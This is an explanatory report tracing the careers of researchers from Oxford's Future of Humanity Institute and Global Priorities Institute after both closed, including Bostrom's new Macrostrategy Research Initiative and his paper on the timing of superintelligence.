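For at least as many people, the next job is untraced. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki, gives leaving dates for four of them: Rafaela Hillerbrand (2008), Eric Mandelbaum (2011), Nick Beckstead (2014) and Ben Levinstein (2016). Ough gives dates for three more: Niel Bowerman (2017), Singh (2022) and Jan Kulveit (2023). Owain Evans's next job is also untraced. He joined in 2015 and, with two research scholars, helped to create a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, which major developers still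 used in 2024.

Most of the people who can be traced are those who have been written about. Junior staff who took ordinary jobs are probably missing from the table, so it represents FHI's well-known researchers better than its staff as a whole.

### The long-serving researchers

Sandberg joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed for 18 years. The University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'Future'*, an undated directory of experts, also lists him at the Oxford Martin School and Reuben College. It still names Bostrom as FHI's director, so it doesn't show whether Sandberg kept either post after the closure. By November 2024 he had joined the new Mimir Center and was about to publish *Grand Futures*, a huge book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations can achieve. FHI had a research programme of the same name, and Sandberg wrote in his final report that most of its results would appear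 in the book.

Drexler, an engineer known as the father of nanotechnology, came to FHI in 2011. His main contribution to the study of AI was *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that many separate AI services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence without any single system that pursues its own goals. He was still working on AI governance and strategy in late 2024.

Armstrong also arrived in 2011. His work at FHI on AI systems that accept correction included a 2016 paper with Laurent Orseau on agents that people can safely interrupt. He still works on AI safety, now as chief mathematician of a start-up trying to develop fundamentally safe AI. Ough includes him among the researchers whom the faculty's "administrative headwinds" dispersed, but doesn't say when he left, which may have been years before the closure.

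Jan Leike was giving talks as an FHI researcher in June 2016. He then went to DeepMind, where he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Every major chatbot has since relied on this method. He later ran alignment research at OpenAI, and by late 2024 he was at Anthropic. His skills are enough to explain why he would go to an AI company, even without the hiring freeze or the quarrel with philosophers.

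Grace's survey of AI researchers continued elsewhere. She ran the first version, published in 2017, with Evans, Allan Dafoe and others. Respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. AI Impacts grew out of this collaboration and collects expert views on the future of AI. Grace and new colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and respondents expected human-level AI sooner each time.

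Two people, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Beard, went to Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) there in 2012 while he was still FHI's administrator, and became CSER's founding executive director. He wrote in the forum discussion of Sandberg's report that he left FHI partly because he disliked its culture of overwork. Beard worked on FHI's population ethics project in 2015 and 2016, and was a senior research associate at CSER in early 2025.

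People also moved from FHI to GPI. In June 2016 FHI recruited Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill to start a joint programme with the Centre for Effective Altruism on the philosophical foundations of effective altruism. Two years later Greaves was directing GPI.

### The first Research Scholars

The best evidence of where people went while FHI was still doing well comes from its first Research Scholars. According to *Open Positions at FHI*, the programme was for people who had not yet done a doctorate and for postdocs who wanted to change fields. The first scholars arrived in 2018 and finished in about autumn 2020, just as the freeze was starting. Ten were leaving, and FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. The other two did not yet want theirs made public.

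Three of the eight stayed at FHI. Nelson continued as acting co-lead of the biotechnology team while finishing her doctorate, Chris van Merwijk joined the AI safety team, and Max Daniel became project manager of the programme he had just completed. Two more stayed at the university. Carina Prunkl took a postdoctoral fellowship at the new Institute for Ethics in AI, and Ondrej Bajgar was offered a doctoral place in autonomous intelligent machines, funded by a British research council and DeepMind. He also kept an affiliation with FHI.

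Only three left Oxford or began working independently. Ashwin Acharya became an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and began a part-time master's at Georgetown University. Xavier Tierney went to the London School of Economics for a master's in economics. Ozzie Gooen was going to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given him $200,000.

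Even at its peak, FHI did not keep most of its scholars, but more than half of those with known plans stayed in Oxford. Three out of ten had a job at FHI, and Sandberg guesses that the same share of recruits were offered a contract extension. The match is partly luck, since the scholars were on a training scheme and one of the two whose plans were private could also have had a job at FHI.

The freeze largely closed that route. A scholar who finished in 2022 had much less chance of moving into a research post at FHI. Scholars left because their two years ended and there was usually no post for them, not because they were dismissed. This explains why Sandberg says FHI lost "especially the promising and diverse cohort of junior researchers" to the freeze.

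None of the eight announced a job at an AI company or in government. By 2025, people finishing GovAI's fellowships were going to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. The difference is probably due more to the number of such jobs in each year than to anything that happened at Oxford. The two programmes also trained people for different work.

### Where they ended up

Sixteen people have a known destination, counting the five scholars who left FHI and the people in the table, but excluding Drexler and Hammond.

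| Type of destination | People | | Place | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or academic centre | 7 | | Oxford | 5 |
| New or small research organisation | 5 | | United States | 3 |
| Think tank | 2 | | Cambridge | 2 |
| AI company | 2 | | London | 2 |
| Government | 0 | | Stockholm | 1 |
| Funder | 0 | | not given | 3 |

The count of zero for government is a little misleading, because several junior FHI researchers took temporary government posts and Jade Leung, who now advises the prime minister on AI, came from the governance team. The academic total includes two students, Bajgar and Tierney.

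The table's London row has only two people, one of whom was going to study for a year or so. Leike's first job after FHI was at DeepMind in London, but the table lists him under the United States, where he later moved. Most of the FHI alumni known to have ended up in London got there through GovAI, which moved its office there in 2025. The others spread out with no obvious centre, and Oxford still has more of them than any other city. This is partly because the scholars' plans describe 2020, and several of them have presumably moved since.

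### The biosecurity team

FHI's biosecurity team grew out of two small grants. Piers Millett arrived in August 2016, and a month later Open Philanthropy recommended a $115,652 grant to support his work. Gregory Lewis received £15,000 from Effective Altruism Grants in 2017 to research biological risks with FHI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had also been an administrator at the institute, represented it at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva that December. Nelson joined through the Research Scholars Programme.

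They worried most about new techniques that would let many more people create dangerous pathogens. Some of their work was on information hazards, meaning true information that can cause harm. For example, a biologist who publishes a way to make a virus spread more easily may help both vaccine makers and attackers. Lewis, Millett, Sandberg and others wrote about how to handle such cases in 2019. A 2020 paper argued for better methods of tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it. Lewis and David Manheim also compiled a record of accidents that exposed people to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, which became useful when the origin of COVID-19 was disputed.

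In early 2020 the team warned its colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which reached 10,000 users a day and did custom analysis for several governments. The project could not expand because the university would have found it too difficult to accept a donor's grant. A study by Jan Brauner, Kulveit and others, published in *Science* in 2021, estimated how well different government measures had slowed the virus.

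The biosecurity team's four researchers seem to have left separately, and there is no sign that they tried to leave as a unit, as the governance team had done. Only Nelson's next post is clear. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Team* page in May 2024 listed her as head of biosecurity policy at the centre, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks.

Nelson already knew the people at the centre. In 2021 it had published *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. Its eleven authors included Nelson, Lewis, Millett and Ord, as well as the centre's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, and Jess Whittlestone, who now runs the centre's AI policy work. A government minister mentioned the report favourably in a speech. Nelson's move therefore looks like a continuation of her policy work in a place set up for it. It is less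 clear whether anyone took over the team's more academic research.

Her leaving date is unknown, and the May 2024 list is from a month after the closure, so she could have been at FHI until the end. But a think tank rarely appoints a department head within a month, and by then the centre also had a senior manager for biosecurity policy.

### What the closure caused

Sandberg, Drexler, Ord, Bostrom and Hammond lost their FHI posts when the institute closed. They had to continue their work elsewhere, in Ord's case in another part of Oxford. Where each went presumably depended on their own interests and contacts.

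The closure cannot have caused departures before late 2023, when the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Many people had left even before the freeze. Hillerbrand was at FHI for 22 months, Beckstead for 17 and Mandelbaum for 13, all less than the two or three years of a standard contract. FHI had high turnover, so it would have had many scattered alumni even if it had stayed open for another decade.

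The reasons people left between late 2020 and late 2023 are hard to establish. Cotton-Barratt blamed Bostrom's management, including his dealings with the university. Singh described FHI's decline as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The university's rules had stopped a project Kulveit cared about, but he stayed for roughly three more years, and Ough does not say why Kulveit left. The freeze probably played some part in all three departures, but it is impossible to say how much, because other organisations began competing for people with their experience in the same years.

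FHI's hiring practices made its staff unusually mobile. In the forum discussion, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected to Sandberg's praise for short contracts. He argued that they suit untested junior researchers but put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a permanent post for two uncertain years. If Chappell is right, FHI had selected people who were willing to move on, and they left quickly when the freeze came.

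### Was the scattering a gain or a loss?

Several former staff think FHI had done its job. Carrick Flynn wrote in the forum discussion, "FHI's mission has replicated and spread and diversified. It is safe now." He thought FHI had once been almost alone, and that its work might have died out if the administrators had not kept the place going. Bostrom wrote on his website that support for such work had become much broader and that FHI "has basically served out its purpose". FHI made the same case in its closing statement, noting that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue topics that were once studied only at the edge of a philosophy department.

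FHI's researchers had always meant to find neglected topics, show that progress was possible, attract others to the work and then move on. They largely wound down their work on human enhancement once the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. They handed their research on insurance models to another Oxford institute, and a study of how many jobs computers might take over led to a separate programme at the Oxford Martin School.

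Sandberg suspects that FHI's members came to share a picture of the world and the future that was not challenged enough. He argues that separate organisations can criticise each other, and that if one fails the others survive. He hoped for more places like FHI but with differing views, and named CSER and the Mimir Center as examples.

But most of the spreading happened while FHI was open. CSER, GovAI and the research scholars' new projects all came out of FHI, which could replace the people who left, at least until the freeze. Their success is evidence that FHI was worth having, but not that closing it did any good. Flynn thinks the mission is safe, but he also thinks that Oxford killed FHI.

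Sandberg praises separate organisations but also sees the loss, saying that a strongly connected one is needed "to build thoughts and systems of substance". In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he recalls FHI as a meeting place where newcomers picked up ideas, problems and folk knowledge, and the staff served as a local memory. Before the pandemic, conversations with colleagues on the way to his office often kept him from reaching it in the morning.

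Some of FHI's work depended on researchers from different fields sharing an office and being free to choose their topics. In 2018 Sandberg (a neuroscientist), Drexler (an engineer) and Ord (a philosopher) wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, about why we see no sign of aliens in such a vast universe. They argued that the puzzle largely disappears once we account for our enormous uncertainty about how often life and intelligence arise, because even an optimist then has to accept a fair chance that we are alone. None of the three had a job that required him to work on this. They no longer share an office, and it is hard to think of an employer who would now bring them together to do it.

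Moorhouse's list of FHI's achievements, posted in the forum discussion, suggests that having the researchers together in one place mattered. He lists 14 ideas for which he thinks FHI deserves significant credit, from information hazards to the reversal test, a way of checking whether people oppose a change merely because it is a change. Judging by the dates in FHI's publication list, all 14 were in print by the end of 2020. Newer ideas have had less time to become famous, and FHI did start substantial research on digital minds in its last years. Still, FHI was most productive when its offices were overcrowded, and none of the listed ideas come from the years when people were gradually leaving.

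FHI's research also implies a risk in dispersing its researchers. In 2016 Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous finding. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If 20 people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 64 per cent. Colleagues in one building can discuss such a decision and agree to abide by the result, while researchers in 20 organisations need some formal way of coordinating. The problem is most serious in biosecurity, where FHI used to advise other organisations on what information to withhold.

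How much was lost depends on the subject. Researchers in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity can now move between several employers. Very few employers hire people to study the long-run limits of civilisation or to search for considerations that everyone else has overlooked. For these subjects, the scattering looks like a real loss, because the group was small and much of its members' value came from working together.

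*Express interest in an "FHI of the West"*, a post from shortly after the closure, proposed a "spiritual successor" to FHI under Lightcone Infrastructure, the Californian nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. The new organisation would give researchers and founders money and a rich cultural environment, and the post's author wrote of filling "the hole in the world that FHI left behind". One reader suggested starting with research weeks, then inviting people for paid sabbaticals of one to three months, and only then considering a permanent group. The reader thought a changing membership might even be more productive. The author agreed with most of this and replied that FHI's disappearance had made the need greater, but that the plan had never been to clone it.

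An FHI member whom Sandberg quotes anonymously doubted that copying the institute's structure would work, believing that a few rare people and the way they thought together had made it what it was. Ord had similarly told his colleagues, in his eulogy at the pub, that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organisation FHI had been, and that perhaps this was all right.

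## The Macrostrategy Research Initiative: Bostrom's new organisation

Nick Bostrom left Oxford when FHI closed and now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small British nonprofit that he founded. Its name comes from the field he pioneered at FHI. Little about it is public beyond its entry in the company register, a few grants and the papers Bostrom has written since.

### A company older than the closure

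The Macrostrategy Research Initiative has existed as a company since 7 August 2023, when Toby Newberry became its first and only director, according to its entry in the British company register, Companies House's *MACROSTRATEGY RESEARCH INITIATIVE LIMITED*. That was eight months before FHI closed. Bostrom moved to the Initiative in 2024, when his Oxford posts ended. Its founding is commonly dated to that year, probably because his *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as founder and principal researcher from 2024.

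The company was founded in the month Bostrom returned from his suspension, before the faculty announced that it would not renew FHI's remaining contracts. It therefore can't have been a response to that announcement, unless someone had warned Bostrom privately. The hiring freeze alone gave him reason to want an organisation outside Oxford.

The Initiative may have begun as a way to employ an assistant for Bostrom at a time when FHI could hardly hire anyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) list of grants from the second half of 2023 includes $59,200 for an application called "Newberry Bostrom Assistant Hire". The money came from Jaan Tallinn through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The list doesn't name the organisation that was to receive it, so the link to the Initiative is a guess, but the application's title does suggest that Newberry was raising money to support Bostrom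 personally while FHI was still open.

According to a comment on the EA Forum post *Nick Bostrom's website now lists him as "Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative"*, Newberry had been at FHI and GPI for a few years. It is unclear when Newberry stopped working for the university, and therefore whether Newberry was still on FHI's staff when it closed. The company register gives Newberry's occupation as chief of staff. Apart from Newberry and Bostrom, no one is publicly known to work for the Initiative, although Bostrom's CV mentions an executive assistant without naming the assistant's employer.

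Bostrom is not a director of the company. He calls himself its principal researcher in his CV and its director of research on a page for journalists, *Media resources and contact information*. Newberry is therefore legally responsible for the company, while Bostrom does the research. FHI's senior staff had once considered a similar split at Oxford. It is much easier in an organisation of two or three people, where there is little to manage. As the founder, Bostrom presumably still makes the final decision on anything he cares about.

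The Initiative has no known office. Bostrom's CV suggests he keeps some tie to St Cross College in Oxford, where he was a fellow from 2005 to 2014, but this is poor evidence of where the Initiative is based. The forum commenter found no website for it, and none has turned up since. Bostrom's papers appear on his personal site.

### What it lives on

The Initiative's largest known funder is Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks a panel of evaluators to estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and software turns their estimates into recommended grants. Some applicants also get a "speculation grant" before the panel finishes. If this is larger than the panel's recommendation, the applicant receives only the speculation grant.

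The Survival and Flourishing Fund twice awarded the Initiative a speculation grant larger than the amount its panel went on to recommend, and the Initiative received the larger sum each time. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $154,000 and a speculation grant of $170,000. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $60,000 and a speculation grant of $80,000.

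The two awards total $250,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker, reportedly added $150,000 in January 2025, which would bring the total to $400,000, or about $460,000 with the grant for an assistant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its next main round in September 2026.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI was about thirty times as large as the Initiative's $400,000 in known grants, and in 2025 alone GovAI spent almost as much as that award. At GovAI's rough average cost per person, $400,000 would employ two people for about eighteen months. Bostrom may have other income from his books and talks, and the Initiative may have unnamed donors, but the known grants could not pay for a sizeable research group.

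The 2025 recommendation for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative was less than 0.2 per cent of a $34 million round, in which the same evaluators recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Such a small share doesn't prove that donors think poorly of Bostrom's organisation. The fund's system is meant to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a small recommendation suggests either that the organisation wanted little or that no evaluator was keen to give it much more. The fund doesn't publish how much each applicant asked for, but one researcher with a chief of staff and an assistant could easily want little.

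The Initiative received the 2024 money through Lightcone Infrastructure, the would-be host of the "FHI of the West". The two projects probably weren't linked, because Lightcone also received money on behalf of several unrelated researchers. By 2025 the fund named the Initiative itself as the recipient.

### Papers since the closure

Bostrom did some of the work he is now known for in his last years at FHI. He published *Deep Utopia* on 27 March 2024, three weeks before the institute closed. The book asks what people would live for if technology had solved all their practical problems. His paper with Carl Shulman on how society might live alongside AI systems with moral status was still awaiting journal publication in 2025, but the version on Bostrom's website dates from 2023.

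He writes there that he is now "mostly thinking about AI-related stuff", and that keeping up with events could become a full-time job. The most speculative of his recent pieces is a 2024 working paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the kind of work that FHI would fund but probably few other employers would. In it, Bostrom suggests that very powerful beings may exist elsewhere, such as advanced alien civilisations or whoever is running our world as a simulation, and that their preferences or agreements may amount to norms that humanity should take into account when it builds AI.

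His 2025 proposal is much more practical and concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Under "open global investment", companies would develop AGI within rules set by government, and people, funds and states all over the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom compares this with a national project like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. His model needs fewer new institutions than either alternative because companies and stock markets already exist, and foreigners who own part of the leading project have less reason to fear it. An obvious weakness is that the profits would go to those who can afford shares, or whose government or pension fund buys some for them.

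### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a recent book that it would kill everyone and that governments should ban its development worldwide. Others compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, just as about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

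His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that people can control would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. The limit is this high because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

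The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people who would otherwise have lived for centuries die in the meantime. In his model, if safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and just over nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 3 per cent.

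Some of these results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If there is no safety progress and the risk is 50 per cent, the best choice in the basic model is to launch as soon as possible. If future years of life are discounted by 3 per cent a year, as economists often do, the best choice is never to launch. If life after the launch is also assumed to be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. The basic model also assumes that people die at a constant rate, which with 40 years of life expectancy means one in 40 each year. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to less than one in 100 a year, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

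In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's overall advice is to move quickly towards the capability to build AGI and then, for many values of his model's inputs, pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He is also a little unsure how strongly to put his case. In the version on his website he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the forum version he calls it "plausible".

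Bostrom's own earlier work raises a serious objection to the model, which counts only people who are alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that even very long delays to technology can be worth it if they make extinction less likely, because so many people could live in the future. This argument was much of the reason FHI studied existential risk. Someone who cares about future generations would find a 19 per cent chance of extinction appalling, and would wait far longer to reduce it.

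Bostrom replies that he left future generations out on purpose. He distinguishes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, from an "impersonal" one, which includes everyone who might ever live and makes existential risk a central concern. He explains in the forum version that he had planned to analyse both but dropped the second to keep the paper from growing even longer, and says he may never write that analysis. He adds that finding the best timing all things considered would mean weighing other important factors, and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

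This answers the charge that Bostrom has forgotten his old argument, but it makes the paper much less relevant to policy than its abstract suggests. The two perspectives disagree most on decisions such as whether to launch at a given risk. The paper is still useful, because many voters and politicians do think mainly about people who are already alive, and Bostrom shows that on this view an indefinite ban has a large downside. A reader who also values future generations still has to weigh that downside against what is at stake for them.

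### An institute or one researcher?

FHI also started small. Bostrom described it to Ough as "a little space" in which to work full-time on big questions. But even in its early years, FHI had other researchers and held events. Two years after FHI closed, the Initiative has no known researchers besides Bostrom, and no known fellowships, students or events.

Bostrom also wrote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* alone, and he put his personal web address on the title page where academics usually put their institution. He thanks ten people for comments, at least four of them from FHI: Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Fin Moorhouse. Cotton-Barratt and Moorhouse now work at Forethought, a larger organisation that also studies macrostrategy. Some former FHI colleagues evidently still discuss their work, but they now have different employers and send each other drafts.

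The Initiative therefore supports one researcher. It succeeds FHI in that it took on the institute's director and some of his research questions, but it doesn't offer junior researchers a place to spend two years finding a topic, as FHI did. This may be only a small loss for Bostrom. He told Ough that he had thought of FHI's researchers as jewels, and had wanted to build an organisation that would let them work with as few distractions as possible. The Initiative lets him work that way, without having to negotiate with a faculty or manage 40 colleagues.

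## Where the Global Priorities Institute's researchers went

Unlike FHI, GPI had not shrunk before it closed. Its staff page listed 16 researchers, including trainees, in June 2022 and still listed 16 in its last version, from October 2024 or later. Nine of the original 16 had left by then, and nine others had joined. FHI was in the same faculty and could hardly hire anyone in those years, so the hiring freeze doesn't seem to have covered everyone working on such subjects.

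Four of the 16 people on the last page were predoctoral fellows, trainees on short contracts. The other 12 make up the closest available list of GPI's research staff at closure, though some may have left in its final months.

### The roster

The table lists nine of those 12 as having left "at or near closure". The other nine people in the table left earlier or on an unclear date.

| Name | Role at GPI | Left | Latest known post | City |
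|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Bales | assistant director, philosophy | at or near closure | Google DeepMind | not given |
| Lucius Caviola | senior research fellow, psychology | at or near closure | University of Cambridge | Cambridge |
| Loren Fryxell | postdoctoral fellow, economics | at or near closure | not traced | not traced |
| William MacAskill | senior research fellow, philosophy | at or near closure | Forethought | Oxford |
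| Andreas Mogensen | senior research fellow, philosophy | at or near closure | not traced | not traced |
| Bradford Saad | senior research fellow, philosophy | at or near closure | not traced | not traced |
| Teruji Thomas | senior research fellow, philosophy | at or near closure | University of Oxford | Oxford |
| Elliott Thornley | postdoctoral fellow, philosophy | at or near closure | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
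| Hayden Wilkinson | postdoctoral fellow, philosophy | at or near closure | University of Western Australia | Perth |
| Hilary Greaves | first director | 2022 | University of Oxford | Oxford |
| Christian Tarsney | assistant director, philosophy | 2022 | University of Toronto | Toronto |
| Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan | assistant director, then acting director | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | not given |
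| Jacob Barrett | postdoctoral fellow, philosophy | after June 2022 | Vanderbilt University | Nashville |
| David Thorstad | postdoctoral fellow, philosophy | after June 2022 | Vanderbilt University | Nashville |
| Eva Vivalt | director | before the last staff page | University of Toronto | Toronto |
| Julian Jamison | economist, on leave from Exeter | before the last staff page | University of Exeter | Exeter |
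| Mattie Toma | economist, visiting from Warwick | before the last staff page | Warwick Business School | Coventry |
| Patrick Butlin | philosopher | unclear | Eleos AI | not given |

Three more people on the last staff page, Tomi Francis, Alexis Ghersengorin and Timothy Williamson, are also untraced. The page doesn't name a director, so Vivalt had presumably stepped down by then. Her *Extended Bio* lists her as an assistant professor of economics at Toronto, which had given her leave to run GPI.

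Thomas still described himself as a senior research fellow in philosophy at Oxford on a page saved in December 2025, five months after the closure. Mogensen's Oxford profile still lists his GPI position, so it doesn't show where he works now. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists Bales at Google DeepMind. In the comments, the philosopher David Chalmers added Butlin, who works on AI consciousness at Eleos AI, a nonprofit concerned with the possible wellbeing of AI systems.

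According to his CV, Tarsney left GPI in September 2022 and spent the next three years at the University of Texas at Austin (Tarsney 2025). He became an assistant professor at Toronto in August 2025, the month after GPI closed, but the closure did not cause the move.

### More academics than at FHI

GPI's researchers mostly moved to other universities, as might be expected from the more conventional of the two institutes. Of the 15 in the table with a known post, 11 are at universities, compared with seven of the 16 traced from FHI. Of the other four, two went to small research organisations, one to an AI company and one to a funder.

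This comparison slightly favours GPI because Vivalt, Jamison and Toma already had university jobs to go back to, and Greaves remained a professor at Oxford. Without those four, seven of 11 found or kept a university post. Without the two people who had left to study, the FHI figure is five of 14. The gap is about as wide as before, but the numbers are small, and academics are easier to trace because universities publish staff lists. Of the 12 people on GPI's last staff page, only four are known to be at universities, and six are untraced. If all six had left academia, the share of this group at universities would be no higher than FHI's.

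Barrett, Thorstad and Tarsney all left for other universities while GPI was open and hiring, as postdoctoral researchers normally do, so the closure probably doesn't explain why so many are academics. GPI had chosen people who published in the journals that appointment committees read, so they could compete for ordinary philosophy jobs. An FHI researcher with a record of unusual reports and no teaching would have found that harder.

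Only three of the 15 are known to be in Oxford, and one of those, MacAskill, works outside the university. Five are in North America, three are elsewhere in England and one is in Australia. Nobody is known to have gone to London, although Bales may have, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there.

GPI kept in touch with people who left. Its last staff page listed four philosophers as research affiliates (Barrett, Greaves, Tarsney and Thorstad), all of them former staff. It also had 11 affiliates in economics, including Jamison and Toma. The affiliates had jobs elsewhere, so when GPI closed they lost a title and some invitations to Oxford but not a salary.

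### The fourteen trainees

GPI ran a predoctoral programme to train people who wanted academic careers in economics. In the job description *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* (2020), GPI offered a salary of £29,176 to £34,804 and a fixed term of one or two years, as the candidate preferred. According to GPI's announcement, fellows would assist senior researchers at GPI and in Oxford's economics department, where they would also have desks. They could attend seminars and apply to take a master's course.

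On its closing page the Global Priorities Institute lists 14 places where alumni of the programme went next:

| Place | Institutions | Alumni |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Chicago (2), Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT's Sloan business school | 9 |
| London | London School of Economics (2) | 2 |
| Oxford | University of Oxford | 1 |
| Continental Europe | Toulouse School of Economics, Zurich | 2 |

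All of these people had fixed-term contracts and were expected to go on to a university elsewhere, in most cases presumably for a doctorate. The United States has most of the highest-ranked economics departments, so a successful programme would send many of its alumni there from any city. The list also covers the programme's whole life, so it doesn't show that the closure drove talent from Oxford to America. It is good evidence that GPI picked and trained its fellows well, and the closure matters here only because the programme will produce no more of them.

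### Tiny probabilities and future people

GPI's philosophers were best known for work on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits and on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Both subjects matter to longtermism, because a project that slightly lowers the risk of extinction has a tiny chance of saving a vast number of future lives.

Thomas and Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI, set out the difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose you are certain of one more year of happy life, and someone offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. That seems a good trade. So does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. But after about 13,800 such trades, you have one chance in a million of an unimaginably long life, and will otherwise die at once. To avoid that gamble,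 you must either refuse a tenfold gain at some point because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement. Wilkinson is among those who would accept the final gamble. He defended that view, which philosophers call fanaticism, in a 2022 paper.

Thorstad criticised longtermism from inside GPI. His *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) argues that people who think extinction is likely should often place less value on preventing it. Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of dying out in every century. It can then expect to survive four more centuries. If we removed all the risk from this century and left the risk in later centuries unchanged, humanity would be sure to survive this century and could expect four more after it, a gain of one. The gain is the same if the risk is 1 per cent, when the expected number rises from 99 to 100. Safety work today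 therefore has astronomical value only if the risk later falls and stays low. Many longtermists expect this, but they have to argue for it separately.

Most of the people in these debates now have academic posts, in four cities instead of one. Wilkinson is a lecturer in Perth and still works mainly on ethics and decision theory. Tarsney is at Toronto and, according to the university's profile, studies how much weight to give tiny probabilities and how to make choices that affect the size of the future population. Thorstad and Barrett are at Vanderbilt. Greaves and Thomas are still at Oxford, where they taught a graduate class on political philosophy together in spring 2025. Greaves's profile on the Rutgers website lists global prioritisation as her main current research interest.

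Moving apart has done little harm to the researchers' work so far. Philosophers often write alone, and these had already been collaborating across the Atlantic. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025 with chapters by several former colleagues. Graduate students probably lost more, because GPI had given some of them scholarships, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. Thornley held one before he became a researcher at GPI.

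### The economics of advanced AI

The closure had the least effect on GPI's work on how AI might change economic growth, because people outside the institute did most of it. The main papers on its closing page are by affiliates. Charles Jones of Stanford wrote about the trade-off between faster growth and existential risk. Philip Trammell surveyed theories of growth under advanced AI with Anton Korinek, who was also on GovAI's first core team. Trammell also wrote *Existential Risk and Growth* with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another GPI affiliate.

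Trammell was both an affiliate and an Atkinson scholar in June 2022, but he was at Stanford by the time of the last staff page, so he left Oxford before the closure. Jones was already at Stanford, which now has the two affiliates most closely associated with this subject.

GPI's economists worked on a wider range of questions. Vivalt had compiled the measured effects of aid programmes such as mosquito nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to identify the best ones, and found that results varied a great deal between studies. When she became director, she planned to expand GPI's empirical research and its network of economists. She also planned to bring in psychologists, and GPI did start a small psychology team, led by Caviola. Vivalt continues to study how policymakers use evidence, now at Toronto, and Toma, who worked on similar questions, is at Warwick. Among the younger economists,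 Fryxell worked on the theory of social welfare and Ghersengorin on delegating decisions to AI. Neither has a traceable post after GPI.

### Digital minds

GPI's research on digital minds was newer and has grown more than its other research since the closure. It covers whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and how people would react if these systems seemed to.

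Caviola took the second question to Cambridge, where he leads a project on it at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* advertised a two-year post there from May 2026. The researcher would study how ordinary people perceive AI consciousness and what leads them to think an AI system has moral status. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reported in 2026 that Caviola had also launched Cambridge Digital Minds, an initiative on the social, ethical and political consequences of such systems.

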